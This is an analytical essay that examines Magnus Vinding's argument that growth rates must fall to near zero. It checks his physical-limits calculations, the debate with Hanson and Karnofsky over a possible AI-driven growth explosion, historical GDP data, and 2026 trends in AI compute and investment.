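# Magnus Vinding's "The Future of Growth: Near-Zero Growth Rates" and the Case Against a Growth Explosion

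## What the essay claims and what it leaves open

Magnus Vinding's *The future of growth* (2017) is an essay about how long computing power, energy use and the world economy can keep growing. Vinding writes on ethics and the long-term future, mostly with the aim of reducing suffering. He concludes that growth at anything like today's pace must end "very soon on a cosmic timescale". To show this, he projects present growth rates forward until they reach the physical limits set by how many operations per second a given amount of matter can perform, how much energy a star gives off and how many atoms a galaxy holds.

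The Foundational Research Institute, a research group concerned with preventing suffering on a large scale, published the essay in July 2017. The group is now called the Center on Long-Term Risk, and the early text remains on its website as *The future of growth* (2017). Vinding republished the essay on his own blog in 2020 and last updated it in November 2022.

Vinding is also known, in a related debate, for doubting that advanced AI will make the economy grow explosively. The essay is mostly not an argument against such an explosion, though it can easily be read as one. Explaining the difference requires a few definitions.

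### Growth rates and doubling times

Absolute growth is the amount the economy adds each year, and the growth rate is that amount as a share of what already exists. Since the 1960s, the two have moved in opposite directions. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk version of the essay, the world economy added about half a trillion dollars a year in the 1960s and about two trillion a year by the 2010s (both in 1990 dollars), while the growth rate fell from nearly 6 percent to about 3.5 percent.

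Vinding's conclusion about the end of growth concerns the growth rate. "Near-zero growth" means a yearly growth rate so low that the economy no longer doubles within any length of time familiar from history. Such an economy may still be vast and add more each year than ours does.

A growth rate is often easier to understand as a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a fraction *g* each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. The last column below gives the time for a millionfold increase, which takes about twenty doublings.

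| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Time to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | about 23 years | about 470 years |
| 30 percent | about 2.6 years | about 53 years |
| 100 percent | 1 year | about 20 years |
| 6,300 percent | 2 months | a little over 3 years |

A "growth explosion" is a lasting rise in economic growth to far above past rates, but authors set very different thresholds for it. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set the threshold at 30 percent a year, ten times the average since 1900. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) also uses 30 percent, but measures it from the highest previous level of output, so a rebound after a disaster does not count.

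Vinding defines a growth explosion as the economy doubling in less than a year. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested much faster growth. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), he found that the long-run record weakly suggests a coming era in which output doubles in days, and Vinding's essay quotes a more exact forecast of seven to sixteen days. Even doubling every sixteen days would multiply the economy by about seven million in a year.

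These differences affect what counts as evidence. An economy that doubled every eighteen months would grow by nearly 60 percent a year, which is well above Davidson's threshold but below Vinding's. Someone could reject Hanson's forecast as absurd and accept Davidson's scenario without contradiction.

The term "intelligence explosion" describes AI and only indirectly the economy. It means a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that capabilities rise faster and faster. In Vinding's account in *When Machines Improve Machines*, the idea usually starts from a machine that equals or beats every human at every kind of mental work. Such machines would design better machines in place of humans, whose slowness would no longer limit progress.

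FOOM is the sudden and local version, in which one AI system races ahead of the rest of the world. Vinding (2017), in *A Contra AI FOOM Reading List*, treats it as another name for a "hard takeoff". Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, debated it at length. According to Vinding's *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, they mainly disagreed about whether rapid growth would be concentrated in one system or spread across a whole economy of machines. Vinding sides with Hanson and thinks spread-out growth is considerably more likely. Someone can doubt FOOM and still expect the economy to grow at a staggering pace, as Hanson does.

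### How firmly the essay holds each claim

There are three separate claims here: that growth must eventually fall to near zero, that the fastest growth may already be behind us, and that no growth explosion will come.

Vinding is confident that growth must fall to near zero, which he writes is "all we can say for sure". This assumes that present physics is at least roughly right. In an appendix he calls the limits a best estimate and no absolute guarantee, but he still thinks the conclusion is "a safe bet". The calculations he cites run from about 250 years for computing to about 2,500 years for energy use, which is "soon" only compared with the lifespan of a civilization that might last a trillion years. None of them gives a reason to expect slower growth in the next decade or two.

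He is much more tentative about whether peak growth, the time when the growth rate is the highest it will ever be, has already passed. The limits persuade him that the peak must be close on a scale of centuries, but it could be in the past or the future. The evidence for a past peak is that the growth rate has fallen since the 1960s, even as the economy has doubled several times. Vinding infers from this that a past peak "cannot be ruled out" and that its probability is "non-trivial", though he adds that he is not calling it the most likely case.

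Vinding leaves open the possibility of a growth explosion. He writes that the path toward near-zero growth "remains an open question", and that the present decline could be a temporary dip before growth rates rise significantly above those of the 1960s. Vinding also works out that, if Hanson were right, expansion that would take ten thousand years at today's rate would take less than a century, and the economy would reach near-zero growth within a century or two.

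In the essay, a growth explosion is one of the ways growth might end. The physical limits Vinding cites cap how large the economy can become but not how fast it gets there, so they don't rule out an explosion, although the title and the long opening discussion of physics may suggest that they do. If the ceiling were, for illustration, a million times today's output, an economy growing at 3 percent a year would reach it in about 470 years, and one doubling every two months would reach it in a little over three. In both cases, growth would be near zero from then on. A ceiling would rule out an explosion only if it were at most a few doublings away, and the cosmic limits in the essay are much further away than that.

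One sentence in the current text, which was not in the original, does lean against faster growth. Vinding writes that the long decline "tentatively suggests" we should not expect rates significantly above today's to last. He bases this on the record of past growth, not on physics, and it is in slight tension with his later remark that growth could well speed up again.

### What changed between the two versions

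The sections on physical limits are almost word for word the same in the 2017 and 2022 versions. Nearly all the substantive revisions concern the idea that growth rates have already peaked.

The 2022 version lowers its figure for the current growth rate from about 3.5 percent to about 3 percent. It also replaces a sentence from the 2017 Center on Long-Term Risk version with the one just quoted. In the earlier sentence, Vinding wrote that anyone more than 90 percent sure of faster growth in the future was overconfident, and he suggested in a footnote that this described many readers of "singularity" literature. The new sentence makes a stronger claim, though it sounds milder, because someone who thought faster growth 80 percent likely could have accepted the 2017 sentence but not the 2022 one.

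Vinding also removed a section on a "roughly symmetric" model of growth, in which the growth rate peaks around 1965 and then falls with each doubling of the economy, mirroring its earlier rise. A table extended the projection to 2992, when the economy would be 32 times its 2012 size and growing at 0.13 percent a year. Even at that near-zero rate, it would add about three trillion dollars annually, more than in 2012.

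Vinding admitted in a footnote that the model doesn't fit the data exactly. The three doublings before 1965 took 65 years and the three after it took 47, while true symmetry would require equal spans. He still thought rough symmetry was a decent first approximation. The 2022 text drops this section but keeps a later remark that the symmetric model "certainly deserves some weight", without explaining what the model is.

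The current version also omits the discussion of absolute growth and several references to other forecasters. One was to the economist William Nordhaus, who tested whether the economy was approaching a singularity and concluded that it did not appear to be, though he did not rule one out eventually. Another was to Paul Daugherty and Mark Purdy, who predicted that AI would raise growth, but only to around 3 percent by 2035 in most of the developed economies they studied. This was the essay's only passage on how AI might affect economic growth, so the current version is an odd text to cite as an argument about AI.

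### Where Vinding argues against an explosion

He makes that argument elsewhere, beginning with his 2016 book *Reflections on Intelligence* (revised in 2024), where he treats human thinking as one input to progress among many. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Vinding (2018) applied the point to "AI-powered runaway growth" and said he was sceptical of it. He makes the argument most directly in a short 2021 post, *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, which draws on economists' forecasts and on slowing progress in science and computer hardware. He says there that he does not consider an explosion "the most likely future outcome". This is a fairly modest claim, since an outcome can be quite likely without being the most likely one.

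In a 2022 post contrasting two models of intelligence and growth, Vinding gave a probability of under 20 percent that self-improving AI will make the economy double in less than a year. He did not say by when this might happen. In a March 2023 appendix, he gave a less than 10 percent chance that either US or world output would more than double by 2027.

Vinding's estimate of "under 20 percent" still allows a chance of almost one in five for an event without precedent in economic history, and it doesn't cover milder explosions. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives at least a 10 percent probability to AI driving 30 percent growth this century. The two estimates are compatible because Davidson's is a lower bound on the probability of a smaller event, while Vinding's is an upper bound on the probability of a larger one. Davidson also finds stagnation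 "highly plausible", so on the numbers alone the two are closer than the labels of believer and sceptic suggest.

The 2017 essay plays a small part in this later case. In 2022, Vinding cites it among the fuller statements of his reasons and argues that if growth must end within a few centuries or millennia, a slowdown already under way should not surprise anyone. Here he uses the limits to support a much weaker claim than that growth cannot explode. The reading list includes the book and the posts of 2018, 2021 and 2022 among his own writings against FOOM, but not the growth essay.

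Vinding also does not conclude that the risks of AI can be ignored. The EA Forum (2020), the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, files his reading list under "AI risk skepticism", which it defines as doubt about arguments that advanced AI poses a catastrophic or existential risk. The label fits him badly, since he wrote in the 2018 critique that AI "undoubtedly poses many serious risks". He was disputing the claim that altruists can expect to do the most good by focusing on it. More recently, in *Thoughts on AI pause*, he described a "massive moral urgency" in preventing horrific outcomes under AI control, and a similar urgency in preventing them under human control.

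Vinding's doubts about speed bear more on which dangers deserve attention. He argues that AI could come to dominate the future over many decades or even centuries, and that such a gradual change could matter as much as a sudden one. Bad values could also become permanently entrenched in a slow-growing world, though he thinks the chances of preventing this may well be better there.

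## Physical limits and what they show about future growth

Vinding takes his limits from four calculations by other people, two about computers, one about energy and one about the economy.

### Computing

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated how fast a one-kilogram computer could run. A logical operation moves a physical system from one distinguishable state to another, and quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for that move. This time shrinks as the available energy rises, so a system with energy *E* can perform at most 2*E*/πħ operations per second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. Lloyd used all the energy in a kilogram of matter (*E* = *mc*²) and got about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. The number of distinct states the matter can take separately limits memory to about 10³¹ bits.

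Computers at the time performed about 10¹⁰ operations per second, some forty powers of ten fewer. Moore's law is the observation that computing power doubles roughly every two years. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 133 doublings, or 266 years, which Lloyd gives as 250. He calls this extrapolation "highly unlikely" and does not guarantee that anyone could build the machine, which would look from outside like matter at a billion degrees.

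This limit applies to one kilogram of matter. A civilization that reached it could still increase its computing power by using more matter, and converting the whole mass of the Earth would allow about 82 further doublings. So the 250 years alone do not mark the end of growth in computing, though Vinding's wording suggests they do.

In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman found a limit on computation that holds for any amount of matter. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so everything beyond a certain horizon recedes faster than light and can never be reached. Krauss and Starkman imagine a civilization that sends out self-replicating machines at nearly the speed of light to turn all the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. The radiation can get back only from machines that go no farther than halfway to the horizon, which limits the civilization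 to an eighth of the volume. On average, the returning radiation also loses seven-eighths of its energy to the expansion of space, so the civilization collects a sixty-fourth of the energy inside the horizon. Dividing this by the minimum energy needed to process one bit gives a limit of about 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits processed over the entire future.

They conclude that Moore's law cannot last more than 600 years in any civilization. The paper leaves out the last step, but a single bit must double about 399 times to reach that total, which takes 600 years at eighteen months per doubling. The 600 years therefore seem to start from a civilization's first bit, not from today. According to Vinding, Krauss later gave a figure of under 400 years for our own civilization, which already has more than a century of doubling behind it.

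### Energy

The physicist Tom Murphy made a similar calculation for energy on his blog, Do the Math. American energy use has grown by about 2.9 percent a year since 1650. Murphy lowers this to 2.3 percent for convenience, since that gives a tenfold rise every century, and starts from global use of 12 trillion watts. After 275 years, people would need solar panels of 20 percent efficiency on every square metre of land. After 400 years, they would need panels of 100 percent efficiency over the land and the oceans. They would need the whole output of the Sun after 1,350 years, and that of every star in the galaxy after about 2,450 years.

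Nuclear fusion would not let energy use keep growing indefinitely. Within 1,400 years, any power source on Earth would have to match the Sun's output from a smaller surface, so it would have to be hotter than the Sun. But Murphy finds that the Earth's surface would become unbearably hot within a few hundred years, because almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space.

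He also admits that his assumptions are "deeply flawed", chiefly because energy use should level off if the population does. He aims to show that steady growth leads to absurdity, not to make a forecast. Vinding adds that the figure for the galaxy is too generous, since nobody could cross 100,000 light years in 2,500 years. Turning all the galaxy's other ordinary matter into stars would extend growth by only about 50 years.

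### The economy

Hanson supposes, in *Limits To Growth* on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the world economy keeps doubling every 15 years. After 10,000 years it would have grown by a factor of 10²⁰⁰. The galaxy has about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living, or one person with a standard of living 10¹⁴⁰ times higher.

Vinding points out that growth would come under strain much sooner. After 3,000 years, or 200 doublings, the economy would be 10⁶⁰ times larger. Using Hanson's figure of about 10¹⁰ people today, each atom in the galaxy would then have to support one person at today's living standard. At 3 percent growth, the economy would reach that point after about 4,700 years. In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, assumes 2 percent growth and calculates that after 8,200 years each atom would have to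 support several economies the size of today's world economy.

Slower growth only postpones the problem. Hanson notes that an economy doubling once a century would grow by a factor of 10³⁰¹⁰ in a million years. Expansion into space cannot keep up with such growth, because the volume within reach grows at best with the cube of time. If matter were evenly spread, the amount available to a civilization expanding at the speed of light would grow by about 3 percent per year after 100 years, 0.3 percent after 1,000 years and 0.03 percent after 10,000 years.

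### Failed predictions and unknown physics

Caspar Oesterheld, who commented on the essay, pointed out that people have made apparently solid predictions about the limits to growth before, and that quite a few were wrong. Vinding replies that those predictions relied on questionable assumptions about food and natural resources, while his limits rest on well-established physical laws. He concedes that the old limits often did exist and that people innovated their way around them. They might do so again by drawing on dark energy, travelling faster than light or reaching other universes. He thinks all of these are unlikely, and adds that he could also be overestimating how much growth is possible.

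*Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, for example, gives bounds that are a thousand times tighter than Lloyd's for computers that perform many operations at once, and a billion times tighter for those that perform them one at a time.

Errors of this size matter little. Tightening a limit a billionfold removes about 30 doublings, or 60 years of Moore's law. If Lloyd's limit were a trillion times too low, correcting it would add 80 years. To sustain steady growth, physicists would have to find a resource that itself kept growing exponentially, because a somewhat larger stock of energy or matter would not be enough. Vinding's confidence therefore seems justified for computing and energy.

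### Whether value needs matter

The economic limit is less certain, because economies are not made of atoms the way computers are. The economist Bryan Caplan made this objection to Hanson on Econlib (2009), writing that "Economics is about value, not matter." He argued that a shortage of atoms need not stop anyone from having everything they want if people accept vivid virtual goods as substitutes for real ones.

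Vinding considers a version of this in which the size of the economy depends on the number of possible arrangements of matter. Even a Go board has more legal positions than the visible universe has atoms. He answers that "mere potential states" have no economic value. People pay for the song a file contains, not for the other songs it could have contained. Besides, the number of possible arrangements of the galaxy's atoms will be the same in ten thousand years as it is today.

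Vinding's reply works against the view that possible arrangements are themselves a kind of wealth, but Caplan doesn't need that view. He can agree that people pay only for actual states and add that some actual states are worth vastly more than others made of the same atoms. A disk with a great film on it uses no more matter than a disk full of noise. The huge number of possible arrangements then matters because it gives people more to search through, and Vinding's reply doesn't address the possibility that they might keep finding better ones long after they had run out of new atoms.

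He also argues that every economy depends on transferring goods or information, which takes energy, so economic growth will probably end when growth in energy and computing does. Limits on energy and computing restrict how much people can do, but not how highly they value each thing they do. The blog Expected Optimism reports Hanson's related argument against Murphy that an economy can grow with one input held constant as long as another keeps growing. Hanson still expects growth to end because of "diminishing returns to everything".

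Hanson's reply to Caplan is stronger because it deals with value directly. He imagines a person at subsistence level whose satisfaction rises with the square root of income. This person can choose either today's average living standard, which is twenty times subsistence, or a gamble that gives 10¹⁴⁰ times subsistence if 69 ten-sided dice all come up 1. If the second standard is that good, the person should choose the gamble. Hanson thinks no experience open to humans is worth such a gamble.

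Caplan replied with a thought experiment in *Robin's Atoms* (2009), also on Econlib. He imagined a universe containing one person and a virtual reality machine in which whatever that person thinks happens, and asked why we shouldn't call his standard of living infinitely higher than ours. Hanson asked whether this person would give up half his income for an arbitrarily small chance of using the machine, which is hard to believe.

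In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as a year of world output, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person enjoying a whole year of such seconds. He finds that 2 percent growth would produce an economy of that size in 9,150 years. For growth to continue at that rate for about another 1,200 years, each of those perfect years would have to become about 20 billion times better. He grants that this is possible in theory.

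Limits on energy and computing therefore do not, by themselves, limit the value people place on goods. A finite amount of matter can take only a finite number of distinct states, so if value depends on the state of matter, there must be a best state, and growth must eventually end. Concluding that it will end within a few thousand years also requires a premise about how much people can enjoy anything. That premise is very plausible for humans, but it is a claim about psychology, and Hanson allows that someone might design creatures for whom it fails.

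### How fast the ceiling arrives

Even if all four limits hold, how long growth can last depends on its rate. The table shows how long the remaining doublings would take at different rates.

| Ceiling | Doublings left | At the pace first assumed | At one a year | At one a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching the Earth's surface | about 13 | 400 years | 13 years | about 1 year |
| The Sun's whole output | about 45 | 1,350 years | 45 years | about 4 years |
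| The one-kilogram computer | about 133 | 266 years | 133 years | 11 years |
| One person's living standard per atom in the galaxy | about 200 | 3,000 years | 200 years | 17 years |

The lowest of these ceilings applies only to an economy that stays on Earth, runs on sunlight and needs energy in proportion to its output. Even this economy could grow ten-thousandfold. At Davidson's threshold of 30 percent a year, that would take about 35 years.

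The speed of light makes the ceiling on growth depend slightly on how fast the economy grows. An economy that doubled every month could not reach the rest of the galaxy in 17 years, so it would be limited to the roughly 10⁵⁷ atoms in the solar system. It would then have about 156 doublings left, which would take 13 years.

Karnofsky starts from the same limits as Vinding but reaches a very different outlook. He calculates that the economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most 20. He concludes from the limits only that the present pace of growth cannot last, and he sees three ways it could end: stagnation, explosion and collapse. He describes stagnation as a gradual slowing but doesn't think it is the most likely outcome, because growth has accelerated over thousands of years and a curve that his colleague David Roodman fitted to this record implies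 infinite growth this century. He considers collapse a real possibility but doesn't say whether it is more likely than stagnation.

Vinding objects that Karnofsky neglects a fairly undramatic future in which growth rates keep falling very gradually, as they have since the 1960s. This is a little unfair, since Karnofsky does mention this path. But he gives it little attention, and it hardly fits his image of humanity as passengers on a plane racing down a runway, about to speed up, stop or meet with something else weird.

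Growth could also decline gradually and end without the economy coming near a physical ceiling. If growth began at 3 percent a year and the rate halved every fifty years, the economy would never exceed about eight and a half times its present size, or roughly three doublings. Growth would have stopped for some other reason, such as new ideas becoming harder to find. Physical limits therefore give little reason to think that a slowdown should already be under way.

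Recent estimates for AI put the ceilings closer than Lloyd's but still far off. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, measures the distance in "effective compute", which counts better software as if it were extra hardware. Its *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that effective compute could grow by about 13 powers of ten through better software and about 6 more through better chip technology. Producing more chips would bring the total to 20 to 30 powers of ten, or 66 to 100 doublings. Software alone would account for 43 of those doublings, which would take less than four years at one a month.

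These figures are rough, and Forethought says it is less confident in the methods of its related note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). They also can't be subtracted from Lloyd's figure, because he counts raw operations and leaves out how well software uses them. Forethought also expects an intelligence explosion to be faster and bigger if the limits are further away. Limits may therefore affect the pace of progress before anyone reaches them, though limits this distant leave room for an enormous acceleration first.

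### An unusual time

Vinding also concludes from the arithmetic of these limits that we seem to live at a very special time in history, though he writes that we should not normally expect to. If civilization lasts, its highest growth rates will probably all fall within a couple of centuries of today.

Vinding suggests that people alive now may be able to influence the long-term future more than anyone before or after them. He compares civilization to a balloon with shifting patterns on its surface. The patterns present while the balloon is being inflated grow with it and have a lasting effect. He adds that a civilization on one planet seems much easier to change than one spread across countless star systems. If so, he argues, altruists should give more weight to the far future.

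Vinding calls the link between growth and influence "far from clear". Small changes might matter most when absolute growth is highest, which could be much later, or they might have mattered most in the distant past, when each person made up a far larger share of humanity. Some fields are also less sensitive to small changes than others. Natural scientists would probably converge on the same discoveries whoever they were, while moral philosophy may depend more on particular people.

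The limits make this an unusual millennium, but they don't show which decades matter most. If influence over the far future rises and falls with the growth rate, and growth peaked in the 1960s, then people had more influence in 1965 than they have now, even though they had no advanced AI to shape. If a growth explosion is still to come, the decisive period will be the few years or decades in which it happens.

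## Do falling growth rates show that the peak is past?

Physical limits do not establish when growth peaks, so the case that the peak has passed rests on the economic record. For most of history, that record is little more than one table of estimates in Brad De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), which covers world output from the Stone Age to 2000. Hanson and Vinding both rely on these estimates but draw opposite conclusions from them.

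### Hanson's eras and Vinding's doublings

Hanson divides history into eras, each with its own steady growth rate. By his estimates, the economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years while people hunted and gathered, every 1,000 years once they farmed, and every 15 years under industry. He finds that the eras lasted for similar numbers of doublings and that growth sped up by a similar factor at each change. If the next change resembles the earlier ones, it should come within about seven more doublings, which Hanson puts at seventy years, and the economy should then double every seven to sixteen days.

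That range is much too narrow for a pattern with only two jumps. On the same round numbers, growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and about 67-fold with industry. Applying those factors to a 15-year doubling time gives a new doubling time of between 22 and 82 days. An early paper, Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), gave an even wider range for the next doubling time, from one month to four years. An economy that doubled every four years would grow by 19 percent a year, which is still below Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. Hanson also accepts that the economy may be nearing limits that rule out any faster era.

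Vinding counts doublings of the world economy instead of eras. The economy has doubled about three times since the 1960s, yet its growth rate has fallen from more than 5 percent a year to about 3. Before that, he writes, growth had always been faster after three doublings, "rare fluctuations aside". This is his main evidence that the growth rate has already peaked, and he thinks Hanson overlooked it.

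The contrast looks sharper from 1955. De Long puts world output that year at 5,430 billion in 1990 dollars, and growth was a little below 6 percent. Four doublings bring output to about 87,000 billion, which is roughly Vinding's figure for today. Growth has fallen by almost half over that period.

The 1955 figure contains an unusual adjustment. De Long reckoned that about three-quarters of today's spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, so he added a further fourfold rise in output per person since then, a multiplier he chose "somewhat arbitrarily". Without it, output in 1955 was 6,914 billion. Four doublings would bring that to about 110,600 billion, but output has doubled only about three and a half times. Growth between 1950 and 1970 is then 4.9 percent a year instead of 5.6. The slowdown appears with or without the adjustment, but is milder without it.

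### Sixty years against 2,300

The last three doublings of the economy before the Industrial Revolution took from about 600 BC to 1715, and the latest three took about sixty years. Vinding sees the length of the earlier span as a reason to trust his rule, because it gave civilization time to become better at growing. But if growth speeds up because people have had centuries to invent things, sixty years without a speed-up is not very surprising.

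Doublings are the right unit only if growth depends on the size of the economy, for instance because more people have more ideas. That theory is respectable, and it also underlies the forecasts of explosive growth that Vinding rejects.

Counting in doublings also hides long slumps. In De Long's estimates, output grew by about 0.15 percent a year from 1000 to 400 BC, then by only about 0.03 percent a year for the next thousand years before growth recovered. Output completed less than half a doubling during that slump, so the slump hardly shows up in Vinding's count.

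The rule looks doubtful over at least one stretch. World output roughly doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC. It also roughly doubled between AD 1 and 1000, slightly more slowly, although the economy had gone through more than three doublings in between. This fits Hanson's picture of a steady farming era better than it fits Vinding's rule. The rule does better over shorter spans, but the figures are too rough to be read that finely.

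De Long's figures for world output before 1820 are very rough. Nobody measured world income then, so he inferred income per person from population growth, using a relationship he found between 1820 and about the Second World War, when population grew faster if income per person was higher. His early output figures therefore use population twice, once to count people and once to guess how rich they were. Scholars' population estimates mostly agree, but De Long warns that this does not make them correct.

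There is little to check the early figures against. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background paper for the book *What We Owe the Future*, found only two long-run series that came close to best practice, De Long's and the Maddison Project's. Vinding concedes that the early figures are far from reliable but doubts that the errors could overturn his rule. Hanson has the same problem, since he built his series by modifying De Long's.

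### What slowed down after the 1960s

The modern figures are much better. The table combines two World Bank series, *Constant GDP per capita for the World* and *Population Growth for World*, from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. All figures are average annual growth in percent.

| Period | Output per person | Population | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
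| 1970–1980 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 1980–1990 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 1990–2000 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 2000–2010 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 2010–2019 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 2019–2024 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

These figures give about 3.1 doublings between 1960 and 2024, which confirms Vinding's count, but they do not show the steady decline he describes. Total growth fell sharply until the 1980s and then stayed at about 3 percent for nearly four decades. Growth per person rose a little from the 1980s to the 2010s, while population growth kept falling.

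Slower population growth accounts for about two-fifths of the drop in total growth between the 1960s and the 2010s. That part of the slowdown reflects families having fewer children, which is not a sign that technological progress is running out. The drop may still last, since birth rates may well stay low.

Growth has weakened again in the 2020s. In June, the World Bank (2026) forecast growth of 2.5 percent for 2026, down from 2.9 percent in 2025 and the lowest since the start of the pandemic. In January, it had said that the 2020s were on track to be the weakest decade for growth since the 1960s. The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) figures are higher, mainly because it gives more weight to poorer countries, which tend to grow faster. Hou Xintong (2026) reports in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that the IMF's October forecasts were 3.1 percent for 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027, after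 3.5 percent in 2025.

These numbers fit Vinding's argument but support it less than they seem to. A pandemic depressed growth at the start of the decade, and this year a war in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz and drove up energy prices. Neither event shows that the economy has lost its capacity to grow faster. According to Hou, the IMF thinks AI has so far added to growth mostly through investment in hardware and infrastructure, and leaves open whether higher productivity will follow.

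The idea that growth has already peaked is also much easier to refute than the idea that no explosion will come. If AI doubled today's growth rate for a decade or two, the world economy would grow at about 6 percent a year, which is faster than in the 1960s but not fast enough to count as an explosion.

### Roodman's curve and Karnofsky's odds

David Roodman's model, which projects infinite output this century, assumes that a bigger economy grows faster. More output supports more people, who have more ideas, which raise output. The model also includes random shocks, so it gives a spread of likely growth rates for each period. In his 2021 post, Vinding points out that nearly all growth rates from 1600 to 1970 lie high in that spread, while all those from 1980 to 2019 lie low, and generally lower over time.

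If the model's errors were due to chance, they would fall above and below its predictions in no particular order. A long run of high values followed by a long run of low ones suggests that something the model leaves out has changed. Roodman has acknowledged that recent growth was slower and steadier than his model predicts.

The fall in birth rates is the most likely missing piece. De Long found that richer populations grew faster until about the Second World War. Afterward they stopped doing so in much of the world, and extra output no longer led to more people. Roodman's curve therefore shows where the old feedback loop would have led if it had continued. AI might restart the loop by replacing the missing people, but the curve is not evidence that it will.

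Karnofsky accepts much of this. In *A note on historical economic growth*, he calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth and discusses what would follow if the data did not fit. The main alternative, which Ben Garfinkel discusses in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, is a series of separate eras like Hanson's. Karnofsky replies that such a series would also allow a much faster era, though he admits that the eras need not follow a regular pattern. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson similarly argues that 120 years of steady growth cannot rule out faster growth in the future.

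In a comment under one of Karnofsky's posts, Vinding told him that the slowdown across doublings was perhaps the main reason in the long-run record to doubt an explosion, and that he had not seen anyone else discuss it. Karnofsky strongly agreed that the slowdown matters but thought he had already allowed for it. He would give an explosion this century a probability of perhaps 5 to 10 percent based on economic trends alone, but evidence about AI in particular raised his estimate to somewhat above 50 percent.

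Moving from 5 or 10 percent to even odds requires evidence about AI that is nine to nineteen times as likely if an explosion is coming than if it isn't. Vinding's argument about doublings affects only the starting figure. If it persuaded Karnofsky to halve his starting odds, his final estimate would fall from about a half to about a third, and most of the disagreement would remain.

### Chips, factories and money

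Vinding told Karnofsky that he suspected their main disagreement was about hardware. He saw no reason to expect an explosion in computing power when hardware progress was slowing. In his 2021 post, he expected Moore's law to end within a few years, and a year later he cited a projection that it would end around 2025.

He also pointed to the ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. The speed of the slowest machine on the list grew at a steady exponential rate until about 2010, and that of the fastest until about 2013. By 2021, all 500 combined were slower than the fastest alone would have been if the earlier trend had continued. This was good evidence that supercomputer progress had slowed, but the ranking is a poor guide to AI because it uses a test designed for scientific computing, and AI companies have little reason to enter their largest clusters.

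Computing power can grow because chips do more for their price, factories make more of them, or buyers spend more. Vinding's evidence mostly concerns price and performance. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin reports that the cost of a given amount of computing fell by about 30 percent a year over the past decade. At that rate, a dollar buys twice as much computing roughly every two years, in line with Moore's law. Vinding had called a projection of two-year doubling "optimistic".

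The price has since stopped falling. By July 2026, renting an H100, an AI chip that NVIDIA introduced in 2022, cost 50 percent more than in December 2025. Wiblin thinks this is probably because demand has grown faster than supply. If so, the rise reflects a shortage of chips and is weak evidence of how fast engineers are improving them.

Total computing power has grown much faster than efficiency gains alone would allow. Wiblin puts the growth in available computing power at threefold a year, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, which is about the same rate. Moore's law would give about 40 percent a year. So an explosion in hardware was already coming when Vinding asked why anyone should expect one, and it came largely from scale rather than efficiency.

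Factories are still a bottleneck. The number of machines that print the most advanced chips grows by only about 20 percent a year, according to Wiblin. The rest of the increase must come from better chips, fuller use of existing machines, or factories switching from other products to AI chips, which they can do only once. Vinding's argument that making hardware depends on other hardware looks stronger here than his argument about Moore's law.

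The biggest surprise has been how much money is going into AI. In 2021, Vinding thought that much of the earlier growth in AI computing had been unsustainable, citing the losses of the AI company DeepMind, which reached $572 million in 2018. Wiblin estimates that the industry will invest about $600 billion in 2026, roughly a thousand times DeepMind's 2018 loss. He adds that the data centres would need to bring in about $600 billion in revenue every year to earn investors a good return, far more than they bring in now. Investment also can't keep growing as fast as computing power. If it tripled every year, it would exceed the world's annual output within five years.

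So far, this boom in hardware has not brought faster economic growth. That supports Vinding's wider view that computing is one bottleneck among many, but only weakly, because most of the new capacity is very recent and businesses take time to change how they work.

### How the dated forecasts turned out

In 2021, Vinding wrote that the growth in computing power used for the largest AI training runs did not appear to have continued after 2018. By 2023, he described a gradual slowdown since about 2018. The later claim is easier to defend because the computing power used for the largest runs had been doubling every few months before 2018. But growth did not stop, and a threefold yearly rise in total capacity leaves room for the largest runs to keep growing quickly.

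Vinding's March 2023 appendix included a calculation by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser that if training runs kept growing at their average pace since 2012, the largest would cost more than the output of the United States soon after 2026. Vinding concluded that the pace could not last, and he was right. The whole industry's investment this year is about 2 percent of American output. This was a safe forecast, though, because a much slower pace was still enough to transform the industry.

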